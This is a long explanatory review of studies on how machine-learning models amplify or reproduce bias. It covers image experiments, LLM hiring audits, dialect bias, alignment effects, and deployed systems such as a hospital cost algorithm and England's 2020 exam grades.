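In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created a pattern whose strength they could set, rather than relying on the patterns already in photographs. They randomly divided the kinds of object in standard collections of small pictures into a positive and a negative class. They then made two groups, inverted and uninverted, by turning a share ½ − *ε* of the positive pictures and ½ + *ε* of the negative ones into photographic negatives. With *ε* = 0.3, for example, 80% of the uninverted pictures are positive and 20% of the inverted ones are.

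Amplification here means the average change in these rates in the direction of the planted link. A model that classifies 85% of the ordinary pictures and 15% of the inverted ones as positive has amplified the link by five points.

The networks did not create a link where there was none, but they consistently strengthened a partial link, usually by more when the link was stronger to begin with. A perfect link could not be strengthened. On the harder of the two collections, the networks weakened it, probably because they sometimes failed to detect that a picture was inverted.

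Amplification was lowest in networks of intermediate size and higher in smaller and larger ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks rely on inversion because it is easy to detect, while large ones can detect everything and use inversion to become more confident. Accuracy kept rising with size, so the most accurate network was not the one that amplified least. Regularization produced a similar but milder conflict between accuracy and low amplification, because the penalty that minimized amplification was nearly three times as large as the one that maximized accuracy.

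Training set size showed the opposite pattern, with amplification first rising and then falling as Hall and colleagues reduced the number of pictures. With very few pictures, the networks may have memorized chance details of the sample and failed to learn the planted link. A model can therefore show low amplification because it has learned very little.

Amplification was strongest early in training and then mostly declined. The networks quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the planted link, but improved only slowly on the exceptions. Hall and colleagues suspected that this happened because inversion was easier to detect than the kind of object, so they trained networks to predict inversion instead, with the kind of object defining the group. These networks weakened the link early in training.

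In a further test, they overlaid two pictures, one that determined the label and one that marked the group. The networks weakened the link between group and label when the group picture was faint and strengthened it when that picture was dominant. If only the group picture were visible, the most accurate rule would label everything in one group positive and everything in the other negative. With *ε* = 0.3, this would turn positive rates of 80% and 20% into 100% and 0%. If the same holds for job applications, a model will exaggerate past differences between men and women most when a CV shows sex more plainly than ability.

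### When one group is harder to learn

Hall and colleagues' measure applies only when the data already contain a link between group and label that a model could enlarge. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, removed that link. Their groups were the same size and had the same mix of labels, but one was harder to classify. In one task, a network had to use the same two labels to separate flowers from aquatic mammals in the easy group and medium-sized mammals from carnivores in the hard group.

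Bell and Sagun used the ratio of joint to separate gaps that Subramonian and colleagues later analysed, but measured accuracy instead of squared error. Across 30 such tasks, ResNet-18, a modern network, enlarged the gap to 1.19 times its expected size, while LeNet, an older, simpler network, shrank it to 0.84 times. The simpler networks had poor accuracy overall and may just have done equally badly on both groups, so LeNet's smaller gap doesn't make it the better choice.

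Making ResNet-18 wider brought the factor down almost to 1. The factor peaked early in training, so stopping early could leave a larger gap. Penalizing large weights had almost no effect, but penalizing sharp responses to small changes in the input brought the factor below 1.

They also tested ResNet-18 on a real task, estimating age from photographs of faces. They equalized the number of faces and the mix of ages across groups defined by annotators' impressions of race. The network was still least accurate for faces annotated as Black. Compared with separate training, joint training widened all but one of the gaps between this group and the others, and narrowed all the gaps between faces annotated as White and the other groups. In a similar test with photographs of household objects, joint training widened the gaps between the poorest quarter of households and the rest.

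Balancing the data was therefore not enough, but Bell and Sagun reduced the gaps by giving the network about 1.6 times as many Black-annotated faces as faces from any other group. Showing the network the existing Black-annotated faces twice as often also helped, but less.

### Why measures of amplification disagree

Hall's group found no amplification when group and label were not linked, but Bell and Sagun did. The results can both be right because the studies measured different things. Suppose that half of the people in each of two groups have a positive label, and that each model makes as many false positives as false negatives. Separate models are right for 90% of group A and 80% of group B, and a shared model is right for 90% of group A and 75% of group B.

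The accuracy gap has grown from 10 points to 15, so Bell and Sagun's factor is 1.5. But the shared model still gives a positive answer to half of each group, so Hall and colleagues' measure is zero. In the weak-test example, amplification is severe by Hall and colleagues' measure, but there is no accuracy gap.

Results about network design can therefore conflict without either being wrong. As networks got wider, Bell and Sagun's factor fell steadily, while Hall's measure fell and then rose. The two studies used different networks, tasks and measures, so on their own they cannot show which difference was responsible. The choice of measure depends on the harm. In hiring or lending, where people want a positive answer, the change in acceptance rates matters most. In medical scans or face recognition, errors usually matter most.

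### Marking English learners' answers

*BRIDGE the Gap* applies a measure like Hall's to a real task, scoring eighth-graders' short answers on California's science test. Human graders had given each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. About 14% of the answers came from pupils who were still learning English, and few of those answers got the top score. The researchers chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each and trained the scoring model on only 1% of the training data, to imitate a question with few answers. Based on the proportions they report, this left about 5 to 26 top-scoring answers by English learners for each question.

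The model enlarged the gap in top scores on all five questions, and each increase was statistically significant. The increases ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the original gap. The effect is small for an individual pupil, but its direction was consistent over ten training runs per question.

The researchers then added 20 top-scoring answers by English learners to each training set and compared four ways of obtaining them. The results below are averages over the five questions.

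| Added answers | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| Real answers held back from training | 0.9 |
| Copies of answers already in the training set | 1.2 |
| Paraphrases of those answers by a language model | 1.3 |
| Good answers by other pupils, rewritten in English learners' style | 0.7 |

Copies and paraphrases added little information about other ways an English learner might write a good answer. The rewritten answers did best on average, ahead of even the real ones, but results varied so much between runs that this ranking could be due to chance. On one question, all four methods increased amplification. Rewriting also depends on separating style from scientific content, which would not work in a test of writing.

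All of these figures are based on the assumption that the human scores are correct. If graders marked pupils down for imperfect English, a model with zero amplification would mark them down just as much.

### Stereotypes in the text that language models learn from

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of such models from different points in their training. It used pairs of sentences that differ by about a word, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

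In one model, OLMo 2 1B, the score rose most steeply in the first 7% of initial training, while the model was learning basic language skills. The score changed little after that, even during the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions.

To compare the models with their training text, Yahia and colleagues measured how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. For example, if "Italy" and "lazy" each appeared in 1% of passages and were unrelated, they would share one passage in 10,000. If they share four in 10,000, the association is log₂ 4 = 2. The more strongly the text favoured the stereotype in a sentence pair, the more strongly the models tended to favour it. This correlation was absent before training and consistently present after 2,000 steps.

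That is evidence of copying, in the sense that the models and the text tend to rank stereotypes in a similar order. We can't tell from it whether the models enlarged the stereotypes, because word counts and sentence probabilities have different scales. The evidence is also correlational, since nobody planted the associations.

A more direct experiment used 25 models that differed only in their training text. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender score closer to 50% on both tests, but it raised the race score on one test and lowered it on the other. Mixing two collections of text had no consistent effect either. On one test, models trained on each collection alone scored 61.0% and 61.9%, and a model trained on the mixture scored 63.5%.

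Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the comparison of training texts used only one random starting point for each text. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten smaller models that differed only in their random starting point, overall scores on one test varied by about 4 points, and scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during initial training. Their evidence is that the ordinary later stages of training left the stereotypes mostly intact, but those stages were not designed to remove stereotypes. Testing alternatives may become cheaper, because *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that models trained on a small collection of text can develop much the same biases, and respond to debiasing in much the same way, as the older model BERT, which was trained on roughly three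 billion words and word fragments.

### Training on a model's own output

Amplification could compound if models learn from text or labels that earlier models produced. In Zhao and colleagues' cooking example, the odds that the cook is a woman rose from about 2 to 1 in the training data to about 5 to 1 in the output. If a second model learned from that output and multiplied the odds by the same factor, 93% of the cooks would be women, and a third model would raise the share to 97%. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) cites earlier work in which repeated rounds of text continuation increased bias by 15% to 30%.

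In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested what happens when a model repeatedly trains on its own text. They trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies, split equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, trained on them and repeated the process five times. In one version it continued the openings of real biographies, and in another it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

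The main measure was a gap score that combined the differences between men and women in how successfully the model identified their professions. A higher score is worse.

| Measure | Before | After five rounds of continuations | After five rounds of whole biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in identifying professions | 13.2 | 19.4 | 13.5 |
| Score on a separate test of social bias | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.71 |
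| Stereotyped sentence preferred | 57.8% | 55.6% | 58.8% |
| Correct answers on a general-knowledge test | 42.1% | 32.1% | 24.6% |

With continuations, the gap grew by almost half and the separate bias score doubled, but the model's preference for stereotyped sentences ended slightly lower. With whole biographies, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell almost to where it began. By then the model did no better than guessing on the four-choice general-knowledge test and had become worse at identifying professions. As with LeNet, the smaller gap may mean only that the model had become bad at the task for everyone.

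Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness worsens before the usual warning signs appear. The first round of continuations supports this, since the gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 while general knowledge barely changed. After that, both got worse. Proskurina and colleagues also note that the model got better at predicting its training text, but in each round that text was the model's own output, so the improvement could just mean that the output had become more predictable.

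### How planted patterns differ from prejudice

When Hall and colleagues change only the strength of a link or the depth of a network, any difference in the output must come from that change. But inverting a picture resembles prejudice only loosely. Every label in their data is still correct, so the planted link is more like a real difference in base rates than a recruiter's unfair rejection. They also chose at random which pictures to invert within each class, whereas a prejudiced recruiter might be harshest towards particular people, such as women with children.

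Every picture also has a label, so selective labels are not a problem. The experiment therefore could not have produced the bias reversal that appeared in the stop-and-frisk simulation.

Hall and colleagues warn that minimizing amplification does not make a model fair, because a group with an advantage in the data keeps it. A hiring model that copied past recruiters' prejudice exactly would have zero amplification.

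## Audits of language models with matched inputs

Measuring amplification requires the training data, which most developers of large language models keep private. A correspondence audit needs only the model's answers. It compares the answers for matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name.

Economists designed the method to study human employers. In the classic example, described in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later experiment with more than 83,000 applications, a distinctively Black name lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

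Real applicants with different names may also differ in schooling or experience, so a gap in callbacks could have many causes. In an audit, the researcher assigns names independently of qualifications, so a systematic gap must come from the names. The method works even better on a model than on an employer, because a model can assess the same CV under both names in separate sessions, with no memory of the first. An employer who received the same CV twice would become suspicious.

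An audit isolates the effect of the name, not of race alone. Keita and colleagues point out that a name also conveys education, income and citizenship. An audit also can't detect a disparity that comes from the applicants' records. For example, a bank's algorithm that rejects minority applicants more often because they have lower incomes would pass the audit.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs of applicants

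Language models learn from text that contains prejudice, so they might favour applicants with White names, as the employers did. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of about 6,000 real American adverts for entry-level jobs, they invented four pairs of applicants. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether to give the applicant a phone interview.

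Only pairs that received different answers affect the gap, which is

gap = (pairs with "yes" only for the White name − pairs with "yes" only for the Black name) / all pairs.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, this is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. The table shows results for OpenAI's models over three years.

| Model | Released | "Yes" answers | Only the White name | Only the Black name | Gap in points |
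|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |

The first model favoured White names and the second favoured Black names. The third gap is too small to distinguish from zero. Nine of the thirteen models released after 2023, which came from eight companies, significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points. The other four had no clear gap. Two of the nine results would not pass a stricter test that allows for the number of models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested for a gender gap favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

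These gaps are much smaller than the one in Boston and Chicago. White names got about 2% more "yes" answers from GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 50% more callbacks from the employers. But the model accepted almost everyone, and it rejected Black names about a quarter more often than White ones.

Names can affect individual answers even when the average gap between groups is zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two applicants in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo, but its differences went in each direction about equally often. Some may be ordinary variation, since models don't always repeat an answer even on the most predictable setting. Others may be reactions to particular names, which could lose someone an interview without showing up in the group's average.

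The evidence for a change over time is weaker than the evidence for each gap, because the audit includes only one model from 2023. OpenAI's three models also differ in size and training, not only in age. Size may matter, since a small Llama model from July 2024 favoured Black names by 3.01 points and a much larger one from November had no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected the preference for White names when aligning their models and later became more precise, which fits the data but which they didn't test.

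### What alignment training changes

*Alignment training* is the later stage in which developers train a model on selected examples and human preferences so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful answers. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested the effect of this stage by comparing ten pairs of models from before and after it, and also studied a larger set of 29 models.

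They generated CVs for 177 occupations and added a statement of each candidate's sex, race and disability status. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times. Since the candidates also differed in their qualifications, the researchers estimated a weight for every characteristic by fitting

log(odds of choosing the first candidate) = sum of (weight × difference between the candidates).

We can convert these weights into the chance that a model would choose a candidate over someone with equal qualifications.

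| Choice | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| A woman over a man | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| A Black candidate over a White one | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| A disabled candidate over a non-disabled one | 49.1% | 47.8% |

The advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, as measured by the weights, and the penalty for disabled candidates grew about two and a half times. The two models in a pair share a design and nearly always the same initial training, so this is good evidence that alignment caused the change. Developers combine several procedures during alignment, so the comparison can't show which of them was responsible.

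Alignment also made the models respond more to qualifications, which had barely affected them before. It raised the weight of a year's work experience from 0.094 to 0.399. If we divide the other weights by this one, being a woman was equivalent to about 3.3 more months of experience before alignment and 3.8 after. Being Black was equivalent to 2.4 more months before and 2.9 after. Having a disability was equivalent to 4.4 fewer months before and 2.6 fewer after.

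Alignment therefore made the models respond more strongly to almost everything on the CV. Disabled candidates lost more of the close contests but needed less extra experience to offset the penalty. The models already penalized disabled candidates before alignment, so the results don't show that alignment created a new prejudice against them.

Wang and colleagues looked for the reason in the public training data of Olmo 3, a family of language models. Of 110,295 alignment examples about safety, 4.6% mentioned disability, 5.8% mentioned gender and 5.1% mentioned race. Examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender and 40% less common than for race.

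They also examined the network's internal values by changing one candidate's label, for example from "non-disabled" to "disabled", and measuring how far this pushed the network towards choosing that candidate. In the last layer of the larger Olmo model, alignment shifted this push by +0.27 for women, +0.44 for Black candidates and −0.08 for disabled candidates.

The internal measurements locate the difference inside the network, but they don't explain where it came from. The training data may explain it. The researchers could test this by adding examples about disability and retraining the model, but they did not. A shortage of such examples might explain why disabled candidates didn't gain the advantage that the other groups did, but it is harder to see how a shortage would produce a penalty.

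When a CV listed no work experience, alignment helped women and Black candidates less and hurt disabled candidates more. This resembles statistical discrimination, since the models may have relied on generalizations about the groups. Wang and colleagues say it remains open whether such generalizations are accurate.

### Judging people by their dialect

Developers know that auditors will test names and stated race, so prejudice may be least likely to appear in those tests. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used dialect instead. They gave models tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They then asked the models about each tweet's author, without mentioning race.

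The study tested twelve versions of five language models, the newest of which was GPT-4. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. These figures are useful for measuring the models' associations but not for predicting real sentences, because no court would decide a case this way.

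The same models often described African Americans favourably when asked about them directly. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, by scoring adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The score of the adjectives that the models linked most strongly with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while the score of those linked with the dialect changed little, from −1.15 to −1.03.

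These associations could come from sampling bias, prejudice in the training text, or both. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because filters remove it. A model might judge the dialect badly because its training data contains so little of it. But Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted text in the dialect better and also stereotyped its speakers more. They tested other dialects and text with random errors, and concluded that a general negative response to non-standard English couldn't explain the results. This makes prejudice in the text the more likely source. They mention online mockery of the dialect as an example, though they didn't trace the models' answers to particular documents.

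Newer models show the same contrast. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with both names and dialect. All 19 called people with Black names hireable more often than people with White names, by an average of 3 percentage points. But all 19 called people hireable less often when they introduced themselves in African American English, by an average of 30 points. The preference for Black names was limited to hiring. Eighteen models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, although the difference was statistically significant in only seven.

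The 3-point and 30-point differences are not directly comparable, because a name is one word, while the dialect versions changed the grammar throughout 15 short texts. Some of the questions also concern convention as much as ability. The models rated the dialect versions as professional in tone 77 points less often, which could accurately reflect employers' expectation of standard English in an application. That expectation doesn't justify the lower intelligence ratings from 16 of the models, since the content was the same.

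Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the kind of bias that is easiest to check. An auditor can easily see that a model prefers the name Emily to Lakisha, but may not think of testing grammar. The results fit this idea, but Törnberg had no access to the companies' training methods and could not confirm it.

Naming the group does not always make a model's judgements more favourable. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate matched tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The difference between dialects grew when the model saw both versions together, and it grew further when the prompt named the dialects. Hofmann and colleagues had found more favourable judgements when they mentioned race, but they had asked about African Americans in general, whereas Kondapally and colleagues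 labelled particular texts. A model may have learned to describe a group favourably without learning to judge its members' writing favourably.

### Word associations

Psychologists use implicit association tests to look for stereotypes that people don't express openly. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted these tests for language models in 2025, and *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes how their version works. The model receives two names, such as John and Sara, and a list of words, such as "professional" and "kitchen", and assigns each word to a name. Most of the models that had passed direct tests of bias still made stereotyped assignments. In response to a follow-up question about whether it could be wrong, ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its answer.

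*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) revisited the question with models that can work through a problem before they answer. Reasoning reduced the associations only selectively. The paper also describes a long dispute over what such tests measure in people. One view is that they detect patterns a person has absorbed from their surroundings rather than personal prejudice.

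This view fits language models well, because they learn which words occur together. A model that pairs "Sara" with "kitchen" may be accurately reflecting its training text. The pairing harms someone only if it affects a decision about them. Keita and colleagues report that Bai's group also found stereotypes when models compared two candidates, so the associations can appear in decisions as well as in word lists. But a word test alone can't measure how often this happens or how large the effect is.

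### Hiring women and paying them less

A model can favour a group on one question and disadvantage it on another. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven models 120 real CVs with different names, which sounded male or female in one version and were neutral, with pronouns in brackets, in the other. The researchers asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether the model would hire them and how much it would pay them.

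On average, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, and they generally rated women as better qualified. Yet all of them except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. The difference was under 3 cents in the dollar across all industries combined. The largest difference in a single industry was 11 cents, for consulting jobs in one test of Mistral. Each question went to the model in a new session, so the lower pay can't be a side effect of having hired more women.

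Gerszberg and colleagues then tested two changes to the prompt, one asking the model to give reasons and the other telling it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither reliably reduced the differences between men and women, although both worked somewhat better for pay than for hiring. Asking for reasons also lowered the overall hiring rate, by 15% to 26% compared with the ordinary prompt and by 34% to 40% when the prompt already included the diversity statement.

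The study began as a 2024 thesis and its models are old, but Keita and colleagues found a similar pay gap in November 2026 with somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o-mini. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs and had five models assess them in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The male versions received a higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1% to 2.8%.

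Those versions differed in more than the name because Keita and colleagues, to imitate real CVs, had described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". They ran a further test on 300 CVs and four models to separate the effect of these descriptions from that of the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded descriptions raised the salary in all four models, both when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter and when it acted as a senior expert. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of the four acting as a senior expert. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

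A model asked about salary may also forecast what the person is likely to earn. Gerszberg and colleagues cite a figure that American women who work full-time earn 84 cents for every dollar men earn. Because pay is unequal, a forecast could be lower for women without any statistical bias. An employer who used that forecast as an offer would repeat the inequality. Neither study tested this explanation, and it would not account for the preference for hiring women.

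### The wording of the job advert

Most audits change the applicant and keep the job the same. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, also changed the wording of the job advert. Six small models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. When the adverts used words such as "competitive" and "dominant" instead of "collaborative" and "supportive", the average score for women fell from 7.53 to 6.72. The score for men fell from 7.11 to 6.85, a drop that could be due to chance.

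For race, one set of adverts promised equal opportunity, while the other asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style.

| Candidate | Equal-opportunity wording | Cultural-fit wording | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |

The cultural-fit wording mostly removed an advantage held by candidates who are not White, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the larger falls in these candidates' scores as a penalty. These candidates began with higher scores, and their averages remained slightly above the White average even with this wording. Mistral was an exception, scoring the other groups 1.27 points below White candidates with the cultural-fit wording.

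The candidates had no education or work history, so the model had little information besides the advert and a label for sex or race. A full CV would probably reduce the effect. The experiment still shows that an auditor who tested only one style of advert could overestimate or miss a difference between groups.

### When the test matters as much as the name

Earlier audits found different results about which groups models favour. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists one in which models gave worse advice for names associated with women and racial minorities, another in which hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, and a third in which recommendations favoured White women. These audits used different models, names and questions, so we can't tell why their results differ.

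Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, kept the models and applications the same and changed the type of question. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalized some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They gave five models applications that differed only in the name and asked for a score from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates.

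The researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups. If names had no effect, about two of these would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so they applied a correction for the number of comparisons. None of the differences was significant after the correction. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names on the five-point scale, while yes-or-no decisions favoured White names by 0.2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

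The order in which candidates were listed influenced their ranks at least as much as their names did. Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between groups was 0.049 standard deviations. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that order matters more than group, but an auditor who often listed White names first could mistake an effect of order for an effect of group.

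When four applications were identical except for names suggesting different races, the models ranked them all equal every time. The researchers later showed the models the request and asked what it was for, and in 89% of cases the models described it as a test of fairness or bias. But the models gave equal ranks just as consistently when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the results don't show that they were hiding a racial preference. Equal ranks are the right answer for applications that are otherwise identical, and they reveal little about how a model treats candidates who differ in substance.

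Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used disguised rankings, in which the four applications varied in quality and each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position. Without being asked, the models identified only 2% of these as fairness tests. With extra data, the researchers could rule out a hiring disadvantage for Black names of more than about 0.05 places. The lending and triage rankings gave less precise estimates and could have missed a penalty as large as the one reported for charitable aid.

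They also nearly reported a false result, even though their study was designed to check other audits. When they reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower because the schedule for that test had paired them with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01. An audit isolates the effect of a name only if the matching is exact.

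The safest conclusion about names is that newer models don't strongly favour White applicants. Gao and colleagues found this with yes-or-no questions, and Vohra and Ravikiran found it in hiring with all three types of question. The advantage for Black names is less certain. Both studies included Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by about one point in Gao's audit, but Vohra and Ravikiran found no such advantage in the combined decisions of their five models. The advantage may depend on the job adverts or the prompt.

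Wang and colleagues' result about alignment is better supported, because they asked the same question before and after alignment and put the candidates in random order. The order had almost no effect on the choices. However, the advantages they measured may appear only when CVs state race, sex and disability outright, which few real CVs do.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested only names and warn that their results may not apply to dialect. Models judged speakers of African American English less favourably whether the task was to complete a sentence, answer yes or no, or rate two texts together. Kondapally's results show that the size of the difference depends on the method, so a figure such as Törnberg's 30 points applies only to the texts and question format used to obtain it.

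## Studies of systems in use and comparisons with human decision-makers

Researchers also study systems in use at hospitals, schools, courts and police forces to find disparities that audits with invented applicants miss. They learn most when they can see which label the developer chose and compare it with what the system should measure.

### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, analysed one widely used algorithm's scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large hospital, along with their medical and insurance records.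 The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%.

Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients to whom the algorithm gave the same score. The algorithm did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it predicted those costs about equally well for both groups.

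| Patients compared | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses at the cutoff for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The difference arose because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost. The scores were nearly calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for illness, so whether they were statistically biased depends on which of the two they were supposed to estimate.

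To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
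| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Only the label changed, so the label must have caused the difference. Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected this way also accounted for more of the illness, but less of the spending.

The study's best-known estimate is that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation behind this estimate replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict, so the smaller figure of 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

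The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### The English exam grades of 2020

A model can also produce unequal results when its historical records are accurate. England cancelled its school-leaving exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and teachers instead submitted a predicted grade for every pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. The predictions were generous, with about 38% at A or A*, the two highest grades, compared with about 25% of actual grades the year before. Ofqual, the exam regulator, used a statistical model to bring grades back to about the level of previous years.

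For large classes, the model did not use the predicted grades. It took the school's results in the subject over the previous three years and adjusted them if the current pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned the resulting set of grades to pupils in the order of the teacher's ranking.

Suppose a class has 20 pupils whose earlier results resemble those of past classes, and the school usually gets 10% As and 30% Bs. The model gives As to the top two pupils and Bs to the next six. If five pupils would have earned As in an exam, three of them lose a grade because of how earlier pupils did. At a school with excellent past results, the same method would give some pupils better grades than they would have earned.

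Using a school's past results to set grades resembles the cautious analyst's habit of moving estimates towards 50%. It can make grades more accurate on average, but it predictably underrates exceptional pupils at schools with weak results. Schools in poorer areas tend to have weaker results, so the errors correlate with social class even if every past examiner was fair.

Small classes created another disparity. Ofqual relied wholly or partly on teachers' predictions for classes of up to about 15, which was a sensible response to the high variance of estimates based on few past results. But private schools have more small classes, so more of their pupils kept their teachers' generous predictions. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2.0 points at comprehensives, the main type of state school.

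Stinson describes the days of protest against class discrimination that followed. The government abandoned the model within a week and let pupils have the grades their teachers had given them if those were higher. More accurate records would not have prevented the problem, because it came from treating a pupil's school as evidence about the pupil.

### When prejudice changes how well people work

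Prejudice can also lower a person's actual performance, which a label then records correctly. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) studied new cashiers in a French supermarket chain. The cashiers worked under different managers on different days and had little control over their schedules, so the researchers could compare the same person's work under different managers. They measured the managers' bias against minorities with an implicit association test.

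On days when their managers scored as more biased on an implicit test, minority cashiers were absent more often, spent less time at work, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Other cashiers' work did not get worse. Biased managers seem to have interacted less with minority cashiers, who then put in less effort. Psychologists dispute what implicit tests measure, but in these shops the scores predicted minority cashiers' performance.

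Suppose a minority cashier scans 20 items a minute under an unprejudiced manager and 18 under a prejudiced one, and spends half of her shifts with each. Her recorded average is correctly 19. A hiring model trained on such records would predict 19 for similar applicants, which would also be correct as long as the managers stayed the same. The prediction has no statistical bias to remove, but it includes the effect of prejudice, so better managers would help her more than better data would.

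Comparing average performance at the chain would not have revealed the problem, because minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well overall. On days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers did better than majority cashiers. Glover and colleagues suggest that the chain had set a higher standard when hiring minorities. If so, the higher standard offset the effect of managers' prejudice on minority cashiers' average performance.

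### How police software can learn from its own patrols

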